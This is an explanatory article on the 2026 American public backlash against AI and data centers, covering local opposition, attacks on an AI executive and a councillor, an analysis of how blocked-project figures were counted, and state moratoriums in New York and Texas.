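# Political and industry responses to the 2026 American backlash against AI

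## What happened in May 2026 and why people were angry

The American AI backlash of 2026 was a rapid rise in public hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) and to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. Pollsters had recorded some unease about AI for years. In the winter and spring of 2026, this unease led to lawsuits, lost local elections, attempts to ban data center construction and a few acts of violence. By May, politicians of both parties had taken up the issue.

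On May 19, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal that pollsters and historians could hardly think of a precedent for public opinion of AI souring so fast (reprinted by the blogger JL, 2026, in *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth*). "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly," said Gregory Ferenstein, who had just run a poll on AI with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had sponsored several bills on data centers and AI companies, explained the change by saying, "People just feel like they're under siege."

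Hawley was one of many politicians who saw the anger as a way to win votes, or felt a duty to act on it. AI executives had long claimed that AI would win people over by improving their lives, but polls showed the public turning against it. Investors had also bet tens of billions of dollars that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers could keep getting more computing power, which requires more data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over these projects, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 48 of them in 2025, worth about $156 billion in total. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* described that sum in its headline as a cost to the industry, although the delayed projects may still be built.

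The Journal also reported that the polling firm Blue Rose Research had followed 39 political issues over the previous year, and that AI had gained importance faster than any other. It still ranked below the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

### Data centers, electricity bills and the midterms

A data center holds rows of processors and the equipment that cools them, and it uses a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Data centers have run websites, email and online storage for decades, but the AI boom made them larger and more numerous. In April, the New York Times reporter Mickle recounted in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022, and that the industry went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

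A data center developer normally needs land-use approval from a planning commission, city council or county board, not from the federal government. In Indianapolis, the Metropolitan Development Commission approved a data center by the developer Metrobloks on April 1, Good Morning America reported. In Festus, Missouri, the city council approved a $6 billion project, and residents voted out four of its members a week later. These small bodies are used to ruling on warehouses and subdivisions, and their members live among the people who object to the data centers.

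State utility regulators separately decide what a utility may charge for power, and they often rule on its contracts with very large customers. Their decisions can leave households paying part of the cost of serving a data center. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and substations for a new data center, and the data center's contract brings back only $80 million. If the regulators allow it, the utility collects the other $20 million from its other customers. Data centers can also raise bills through the wider power market. In much of the country, the grid operator pays generators to be available at times of peak demand. A large new user raises the amount of this capacity that the operator must buy, and usually the price. Utilities pass the cost on to all their customers, so a family's bill can rise because of a data center in another state.

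The anger also came during an election year. The midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, were on November 3, less than six months after the Journal's article. In midterms, voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The results determine which party controls Congress, and therefore which bills come to a vote and who leads the committees that can summon executives to testify. Many states elect governors and legislators on the same day, and in many places voters also accept or reject proposals directly through ballot measures.

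### The grievances

The Journal listed complaints about energy prices, jobs, education and children's mental health, and Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026) excerpted the list the same day. Other reporting from that spring adds water, land and the wealth of the people who own the technology.

Electricity prices were the complaint with the widest reach, since everyone has a bill. Ramkumar and colleagues wrote that data centers had "exacerbated" price rises, a word that leaves room for other causes. The day before their article appeared, the Texas agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called for a ban in his state on new data centers of the largest kind, citing the costs to farmers and the strain on the grid. Thousands of people across the country had also filed comments with utility regulators, many of them sharply worded, about what data centers would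 cost them. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of the public, and their reasons do not always concern the case before it. Ndubisi Okoye, a muralist and advertising creative director in Detroit, wrote to oppose a power contract for a data center that Oracle plans near Ann Arbor. "We do not want any data centers, especially in Michigan," he told the regulators. In an interview, he said he was thinking of the environment and of his own prospects as an artist.

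When the grid cannot supply enough power quickly, a company may bring its own generators, and neighbors then worry about air quality as well. The civil rights organization NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines without a valid air permit in Southaven, Mississippi, just outside Memphis. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative who centered his Democratic campaign for Congress on opposing xAI, said that voters in that Republican area had the same worries as his constituents.

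People who live beside a data center site worry most about water and land. Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, told Mickle that they did not know what a data center was until they learned that officials had approved one 300 yards from their home. The plans called for more than four million gallons of water a day, and Mr. Snyder feared that the pond behind the house, where he fishes for largemouth bass, would drain and become a crater. The Snyders also complained that nobody had asked them about the project. Mr. Snyder sued to stop it and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had backed it. The Snyders call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support President Trump, but the fight brought them allies they would not otherwise have met. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Mr. Snyder said.

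Fear for jobs was less tied to any one place. In late April Meta announced that it would cut 10 percent of its workforce, and Microsoft offered buyouts to up to 7 percent of its veteran employees in the United States. Census Bureau data show that the number of technology jobs fell by about 150,000 between 2022 and 2025. These numbers don't prove that AI caused the losses, since companies also cut staff to pay for other things or because they hired too many people. But executives at several companies had publicly credited AI for steep cuts, and workers had little reason to doubt them. The industry's leaders had also been warning about job losses since the early days of the boom, though Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in January that AI would create more jobs. Musicians, illustrators and writers also complained that companies had trained AI on their work without permission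 and were now selling imitations of it. In Boise, Idaho, the bassist Jack Gardner and his wife Cathryn, who teaches band at an elementary school, founded a local branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. The branch has ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition.

Parents worried that AI would harm their children's mental health, and that students would let a chatbot do the work they were supposed to learn from. Much of this distrust came from social media, which had spread among children before anyone made rules for it. Parents did not want the same thing to happen with AI. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that harmed a young user and ordered them to pay $6 million, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. Neither case was about AI, but Amy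 Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement who now chairs the anti-AI group Humans First, named the "monster of social media" as a reason she joined. AI could also harm adults. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, began speaking about AI in churches after he heard that an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or lover, had nearly ended a friend's marriage.

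The last grievance is about who gets the money and the power. David Wallace-Wells wrote in the New York Times on May 8 that to many Americans the biggest AI laboratories, five companies run by five men, most of whom the public knows by first name, looked like "the new faces of American oligarchy" (excerpted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating*, 2026). As an example, he noted that the United States is short of perhaps 10 million homes, yet in 2025 it spent more on building AI infrastructure than on building single-family houses. The comparison shows why someone who cannot afford a house might resent a data center, though it does not show that AI construction crowds out home construction.

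This complaint also helps to explain the movement's odd coalition. Mickle found parent groups, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists in it, with politics ranging from those of Stephen Bannon, the right-wing populist and former Trump adviser, to those of Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont progressive. They shared a belief that the gains would go to the very rich in Silicon Valley while the middle and working classes lost out. Sanders complained that Congress had barely discussed a technology that would affect everyone in the country.

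People in the industry had another explanation, that activists who expect AI to destroy humanity had frightened the public. There is some truth in this, since several of the national groups have ties to effective altruism, a philosophy and donor network that takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Rich donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have paid for some of them, and Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with past ties to effective altruism. But the explanation doesn't fit Wolcott well, where a farmer paid for his own campaign over a pond. The local movement was also much larger than the national groups. Platformer reported that the number of organized groups fighting data center projects had doubled to 833, in 49 states. Organizations opposed to the building boom told the Journal that some 360,000 people belonged to Facebook groups against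 data centers, about four times as many as in December. Joining a Facebook group takes one click, and the organizations that supplied the figure had a cause to promote, but a few donors are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in five months.

### Boos and gunfire

For many Americans, the backlash became visible at graduation ceremonies. Early in May, Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, told graduates that "artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution," and the crowd booed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that the clip went viral. Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed* places the speech at the University of Central Florida. On May 15, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he told them that the change AI brought would be "larger,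 faster and more consequential than what came before." Schmidt presumably meant this as encouragement, but it can sound like a threat to someone about to look for a first job. Only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 had told Gallup that they felt hopeful about AI.

The violence had come a month earlier. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. The target was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that at about 3:30 a.m. on April 10 Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down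 and kill anyone inside. Police officers say they found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning," which argued for killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses. Nobody was hurt. Days later, gunfire also struck Altman's home (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*).

Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, one over explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and one over an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy. California prosecutors added eight charges, two of them for attempted murder. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. At the bail hearing that followed, Judge Kenneth Wine acknowledged that he might be seriously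 mentally ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him.

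On July 8 a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The defense said that day that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the document is his, it clearly links the attack to AI, but the attack's connection to the wider backlash is less clear, given the illness his lawyers describe.

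In the other attack, on the morning of April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note under the doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS." Gibson's child was in the house. Two days later Gibson found a second, obscene note. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* reports that Gibson spoke in favor of the Metrobloks project, which is in his district, less than a week before the shooting. The Journal described him as having approved a data center, but the vote belonged to the Metropolitan Development Commission.

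The police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. They had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the case in April, so the link to the data center is based on the notes. According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), opposition to such projects had been strong across the county but had not turned violent before. Gibson said he still supported the project.

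## What the $156 billion figure measures

The $156 billion that Entrepreneur presented as a cost to the industry was originally the combined price of planned construction. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, a free summary of a longer report, gives it as the value of projects that stopped or stalled in 2025 "amid coordinated local opposition, moratoria, and litigation." (A moratorium here is a temporary legal halt on approving or building new data centers.) The total includes only projects with a publicly disclosed value. It combines blocked projects, which are not going ahead at least for now, with delayed ones, which developers are still trying to build.

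The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated the figure. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune on May 18, the day before the Journal's article, reported that local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects representing $156 billion. The Journal gave the same two numbers. The coverage now presented opposition as the cause of every stoppage, rather than as something that happened at the same time, and no longer mentioned that the total was based on disclosed values. Entrepreneur repeated this version in the body of its article, and only its headline described both delayed and cancelled projects as a cost.

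The tracker was imprecise too. A few lines above the $156 billion figure, the same page lists $152 billion in "potential investment" for the dozens of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and it doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the larger figure includes projects that a moratorium or lawsuit held up, or perhaps someone updated only one of the two figures. The difference is less than 3 percent, so it matters little, but readers can't resolve it without buying the full report.

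### How a project enters the count

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which specializes in AI security, according to The American Prospect's *Demands for Data Center Moratoriums Surge* (2025). Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, reported that 10a Labs does research for AI companies and other American technology firms. Data Center Watch calls itself a consulting firm and offers to help clients judge the political risks to large projects. It is therefore separate from the movement it tracks, but it probably gets more business when developers take that movement seriously.

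Most of Data Center Watch's evidence is behind a paywall. The full version of its *Q2 2025 Update* costs $2,500. The 36-page report behind the $156 billion figure has the data on each project, but customers have to ask for its price. The free summary doesn't list the 48 projects in the count or show how many are no longer going ahead and what value the tracker gave to each.

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, is free and lists its projects, so it shows how the counting works. It covers about two years up to March 2025. Researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states, and Exponent noted that they also used large language models. The researchers counted a project as blocked if local authorities had stopped it for good or the developer had withdrawn it because of opposition. They counted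 it as delayed if something such as a longer review, a lawsuit or protests that forced a redesign had upset the original timetable while the developer was still seeking approval.

The definition sets no minimum length for a delay. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission rejected a four-story data center in March 2024, and the city council approved it in August. The project is on the list because of that five-month delay. Its listed value, $79 million, is the price of the property alone.

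The figure also depends on judgments about why projects stopped. Data Center Watch warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape," since regulation, the power supply and the market can hold up the same project. For example, Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina, citing changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also petitioned and protested against the project.

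The total can also be too low. Three of the 16 projects in the first report have no disclosed value, so they add nothing to the sum. The report also left out a data center in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, that county supervisors had effectively blocked by refusing to rezone the land, according to Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide*.

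### A few very large projects

The $64 billion in the first report consisted of $46 billion in delayed projects and $18 billion in blocked ones. Three projects made up almost four-fifths of the total. The Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers near the Manassas battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia, accounted for $24.7 billion. A project by the developer Tract in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion, and one in Culpeper County, Virginia, for $12 billion. The 13 projects with disclosed values averaged about $5 billion, but the median project, in Chesterton, Indiana, was worth $1.3 billion.

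The total for 2025 may be uneven in the same way. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reported 20 projects worth $98 billion in that quarter. If the firm did not revise those numbers later, the quarter accounted for 42 percent of the year's projects and 63 percent of their value, and the other nine months had 28 projects worth $58 billion, about $2.1 billion each.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average per project |
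|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* described the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching the scale of all of 2025, but the quarter had over 50% more projects, and their total value was a sixth lower. Opponents may have begun to take on smaller projects, but most of the fall in average project value comes from the huge second quarter of 2025, which raised that year's average.

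The number of opposition groups doubled in those three months, from 396 at the end of 2025, Rogelberg reported. Part of the rise since the first report, which found 142 groups, may come from wider searching. The firm looked at 28 states for that report and has now found groups in 49.

In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), down 40 percent in number and nearly half in value from the first quarter. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described towns and counties that had restricted data centers before any developer applied, and projects that were never proposed can't be counted as blocked. If no project appears in both quarters, the total for the first half of 2026 was still about $198 billion, more than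 for all of 2025.

Headlines continued to leave out the delayed projects. Examples are The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, for the first quarter, and *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026), for the second.

### Announced value and money lost

An announced value is roughly what a developer expects to spend over the years it takes to build a site. When a town turns the project down, the developer keeps most of that money. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion campus and has spent $50 million on land, engineering and lawyers when the council votes no. It can resell the land, so it loses only part of the $50 million, and it can spend the other $9.95 billion on a campus somewhere else. Delay also costs the company interest, penalties and lost sales. Those losses may be large when customers are waiting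 for computing power, but the $156 billion figure does not measure them.

Tract did much the same as the company in this example. It withdrew its $14 billion project in May 2024 because residents had pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August it announced a similar project near the airport in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Under the tracker's rules, a similar proposal at a nearby site is a separate project, so the withdrawn one still counts as blocked. Without it, the blocked projects in the first report total less than $4 billion. Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million data center near Richmond, Virginia, and proposed a smaller building on the same site three months later.

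In March 2025 the tracker listed the Digital Gateway as delayed, with at least three lawsuits against it. In early July 2026, after further protests and legal challenges, QTS, one of its two developers, decided to abandon the 2,100-acre plan, S&P Global reported. The "delayed" label can therefore understate what opponents eventually achieve. The public summary does not show whether the Digital Gateway is among the 48 projects of 2025. If it is, it makes up nearly a sixth of the $156 billion.

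A vote against a data center does not always stop it. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began a few weeks after residents voted against it, according to Lichtenberg.

Lichtenberg also put the blocked projects at between 8 and 20 percent of the industry's capital spending for a single year, "significant, but not structural." He did not show the calculation, but $64 billion and $156 billion are about 8 and 20 percent of the $785 billion that the ratings agency Moody's expected six large companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, to spend in 2026.

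If that is where the range comes from, it divides the full cost of projects that take years to build by one year's spending. A $10 billion campus built over five years would take about $2 billion from each year's budget. The $64 billion also covers two years of disputes, and both totals include delayed projects. Some of the projects belong to developers outside the six companies, such as Tract, and the six also build abroad. The percentages therefore do not measure the share of the industry's construction that opponents stopped.

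### Cancellations and other causes of delay

Counting only cancellations avoids confusing delayed projects with canceled ones. Axios reported that Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, recorded more canceled data centers in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Lichtenberg, apparently using the same data, gave six cancellations for 2024, 25 for 2025 and more than 20 for that quarter. Entrepreneur wrote of "20 more," as if these were in addition to the 48 projects from 2025, but the two counts come from different sources with different rules, and a project that stalled in 2025 and was canceled in 2026 could appear in both.

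Comparing Heatmap's number with Data Center Watch's 75 projects for the same quarter suggests that only about a quarter of the projects in trouble had been canceled. Counts of cancellations also vary by source. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had nine canceled projects in its database in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Many data center projects run late for reasons other than local opposition. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due in 2026 to miss their dates because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Sightline's list had 140 projects worldwide, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity (one gigawatt can power about a million American homes). Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and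 a quarter of the projects had not disclosed where their electricity would come from. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were delayed. In September, Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) added a shortage of skilled labor to the causes.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to investors and technology companies, thinks most of these projects were never going to open on time. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued that Sightline took announcements at face value, including some from developers with no financing, equipment or grid connection. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. They wrote that opponents often stop projects that exist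 only on paper but rarely slow well-funded ones that are under way. Compass, the other developer of the Digital Gateway, had also withdrawn, and they counted its plans among the paper projects.

SemiAnalysis sells a rival product and is scathing about its competitors, but it checks sites by satellite, and figures from Texas give its view some support. By April the state's grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Developers cannot build all of that. If many of the 48 projects of 2025 were equally speculative, part of the $156 billion would never have been spent anyway.

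Opposition can still delay a well-funded project by years, as Knuhtsen and colleagues showed with Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The plan relied on two gas-fired power plants, each just under the pollution limit at which stricter rules apply. The state's environment department found that both could exceed it. In March 2026 it extended its review by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing some 7,155 comments and changes the applicant was about to make. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, but these also needed gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for the first power from 2027 to 2029. Residents, three government agencies and an overambitious design all contributed to this delay,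 and a list of projects held up "amid local opposition" cannot show how much of it each caused.

### Investors

Wall Street took the opposition seriously but kept paying for data centers. In notes that Axios quoted in May, Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint," and the investment bank Jefferies described the setbacks as "sapping confidence." Yet on May 11 Moody's had raised its forecast of capital spending by the six large companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. It considered the chip shortage a more pressing limit than local opposition.

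The companies do have something to lose from delays. Lichtenberg reported that the largest of them had issued around $240 billion in debt since September 2025, and that the biggest three had signed $379 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The companies entered those contracts on the assumption that particular sites would open at particular times.

Mitbestimmung's *Growing backlash in the US against AI* reports that Bank of America now considers local support and permits, alongside the usual credit checks, before it finances a data center. It also reports that QTS decided not to seek bank financing for the Digital Gateway. If other banks follow Bank of America, developers without local support may have to risk more of their own money, and they could drop contested sites before any council votes.

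### Capacity at risk in 2027 and 2028

Counting gigawatts instead of dollars shows more directly how much computing power will arrive late. Very little of what is due in 2027 seems likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October that SemiAnalysis had reviewed the projects in areas with local moratoriums and expected delays at three of them, with about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts. That estimate leaves out a statewide pause on permits in Texas. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses that were already in advanced construction and due in 2027.

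Developers have not yet started most of the data centers they plan for 2028, and projects that still need permits are much easier to stop. Two days before the midterms, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028. They then examined the races for governor in the states with the most planned capacity. If a candidate who wanted to pause construction won every race that included one, the states those candidates would govern would contain roughly 30 gigawatts, just under half the total. If the less restrictive candidate won each race, the exposed capacity would fall to 5.7 gigawatts, about 9 percent. Neither number forecasts how much capacity would be delayed, since a pause affects only projects that still need a permit while it lasts.

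After the election, the energy analytics firm Orennia published a much larger estimate, that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). This is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so it presumably includes projects for later years and many that nobody will build.

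Texas matters most in both estimates. Barkin and colleagues expected it to supply close to 30 percent of the capacity the country adds in 2028, and they called a long permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. The state's grid operator is auditing the requests for power and aims to file its report on December 10, but filing it will not by itself restart the permits.

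## How towns, states and Congress tried to halt data center construction

The governor of Texas ordered a freeze on permits, but most attempts to stop a data center begin with a local vote on a piece of land. Developers look for large, cheap sites, often farmland. The zoning rules for these sites don't allow a data center, so developers ask the city council or county board to rezone the land. If it lies outside the city limits, they may first ask the city to annex it. These votes are usually opponents' best chance to stop a project. Officials normally have to hold a public hearing before they vote, and they can refuse simply because they think a data center is wrong for the area.

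After rezoning, the developer still needs permits. Local staff review the site plan, and state regulators decide whether the developer may run gas turbines or diesel generators and how it must control muddy runoff during construction. Regulators have less freedom than a council because they generally have to grant a permit to anyone who meets the standards. Public comments can still extend a review by months, as they did for Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

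Residents can sue after officials approve a data center, and they often challenge how officials made the decision. In one Missouri case, residents alleged that officials held private briefings and released a 29-page development agreement on a Friday for a vote the following Monday, according to Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*. If a judge throws out a vote on such grounds, officials can often vote again with proper notice, so a win in court may only delay the project.

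Residents can also vote the officials out, or petition for a recall election. New officials can refuse the next permit, but they can't easily undo a rezoning or break a signed contract, because the developer could sue the town.

### What a moratorium stops

Under a typical moratorium, a council stops accepting or approving applications for new data centers above a certain size while its staff write permanent rules. Local moratoriums often last six months or a year, and officials can extend them. In July, Inside Climate News reported that a county in Maryland had adopted a two-year moratorium. Projects that already have permits can usually go ahead, which probably helps explain why SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay so few of the data centers due in 2027.

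Developers can argue in court that a local government had no power to impose a moratorium, or that their project was too far along for new rules to apply. The first argument is serious in Texas, where counties have little control over land use. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hood County rejected a moratorium twice in February after state senator Paul Bettencourt intervened.

A developer can also claim that a moratorium takes its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids, but such claims are hard to win. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of building bans around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The court added that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, which gives towns a legal reason to keep theirs short.

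### Festus, Missouri

Festus, a city of about 14,000 people south of St. Louis, went through most of these steps within a few months. The developer was CRG, the real estate arm of the construction company Clayco. City officials had met privately with CRG for more than two years before the plan became public in November 2025, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2026) reported, and residents were angry when they found out. On February 6 a resident, Morgan Ruzicka, sued to reverse the city's new data center ordinance and its annexation of land for the project. It was at least the second such suit of the year, according to Leader Publications' *Festus faces second lawsuit over data centers*.

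The City of Festus (2026) then announced that it would negotiate a contract with CRG to secure long-term benefits and make the company address residents' concerns. Hawley (2026) recalled in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that when the council met to vote, hundreds of people filled a high school gymnasium and spent hours asking about energy bills, land values and water. The council approved the $6 billion project.

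A week later, on April 7, all four council members who were up for reelection lost. Residents started a petition to remove the mayor and the other four members, according to Tom's Hardware's *Small Missouri town ousts half its city council*. The day after the election, the opposition group Wake Up JeffCo and four property owners near the site sued the city and CRG, Leader Publications reported. They asked the court to reverse the rezoning and the contract, according to NPR Illinois' *Data center opposition group sues Missouri city and proposed developer* (2026).

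The election did not stop the project. Voters had replaced only half of the eight-member council, and by then the land had been rezoned and CRG had its contract. Carbery reported in *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium* that in August the mayor, Sam Richards, had no plans to put a moratorium on the council's agenda. On August 24 a majority of the new council voted to annex more land for the data center (Carbery (2026), in *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*).

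The council had a financial reason to continue. On September 28 it approved a $54 million budget for 2027 that projects a surplus only if the data center goes ahead, Carbery reported in *Rosy budget contingent on data center development*. That day it also authorized an agreement with an engineering firm to begin improving the water system for the project.

Opponents may have won some changes to the design. In June CRG presented a plan for a data center "meaningfully smaller" than the city's ordinance allows, with more space between it and its neighbors and a closed-loop cooling system, which reuses water. CRG gave these details in a press release (CRG, 2026). It had not yet applied for any permits that month, so the final design could differ.

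On October 15, CRG's president, Chris McKee, said preliminary work was still tentatively due to start in November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*). The Wake Up JeffCo lawsuit goes to a hearing on December 10, when the judge could decide it without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*). If the residents win, the council may have to vote on the rezoning again, and the members who voted for it in the spring now hold fewer than half the seats.

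### Maine and New York

A developer rejected by one town can apply in the next, so opponents also asked state legislatures to halt construction. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. Most of the bills must therefore have proposed something other than a moratorium.

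Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, Stark (2026) reported in *Data Center Pushback Hit Record Levels in Early 2026, Report Says*. Data Center Watch also described Maine as having come "within one House vote" of the first statewide ban, which makes it sound as if the bill failed in the legislature. Maine may still adopt a moratorium. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, noted that the state's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause on construction, as has Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia.

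In early June, the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat running for reelection, neither signed nor vetoed it. Fortune (2026) reported that her office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. On July 14 she signed a narrower executive order instead. The order made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium.

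| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center covered | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What it pauses | Environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse | New permits |
| Length | Until the state finishes a study, which Hochul expects to take about a year | One year |
| Existing data centers | Outside the moratorium | New requirements for some of them |
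| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, but not signed |

The study will look at the combined effects of large data centers on the grid, water, air quality and surrounding areas. The order contains no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), though news reports described it as a one-year ban. The moratorium will therefore last longer if the study runs late. The order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. Its size limit gives companies a reason to propose data centers of just under 50 megawatts, much as Project Jupiter's designers kept the project just under pollution limits.

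Besides pausing permits, the bill would create a separate electricity rate for data centers, set energy efficiency goals for them and establish a benefits program for local communities, according to NOTUS. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of its main sponsors, stood beside Hochul when she signed the order in July. On December 2, Gonzalez spoke at a rally as lawmakers complained that the moratorium didn't go far enough. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was by then on its way to Hochul's desk.

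NOTUS reported that New York has at least 133 data centers, compared with about 504 in Texas and 637 in Virginia. A halt in Texas therefore matters far more to the industry than one in New York.

### The Texas pause

Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had been one of the industry's warmest supporters, imposed the Texas moratorium in two stages. In November 2025, at an event with Google executives, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By the following summer he was campaigning against data centers in rural neighborhoods. In an August poll of 1,200 registered voters by the University of Texas, 57 percent opposed building a data center in their community and 30 percent supported it.

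On August 3 Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center that was seeking a connection to the grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose:

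- who owned and controlled the project, and what tax breaks or other public money it would receive
- how much power and water it would use, where these would come from and how it would cool its computers
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on its neighbors

The state would deny a connection to any project that did not comply. ERCOT also postponed a study of the transmission lines that the first group of large projects would need.

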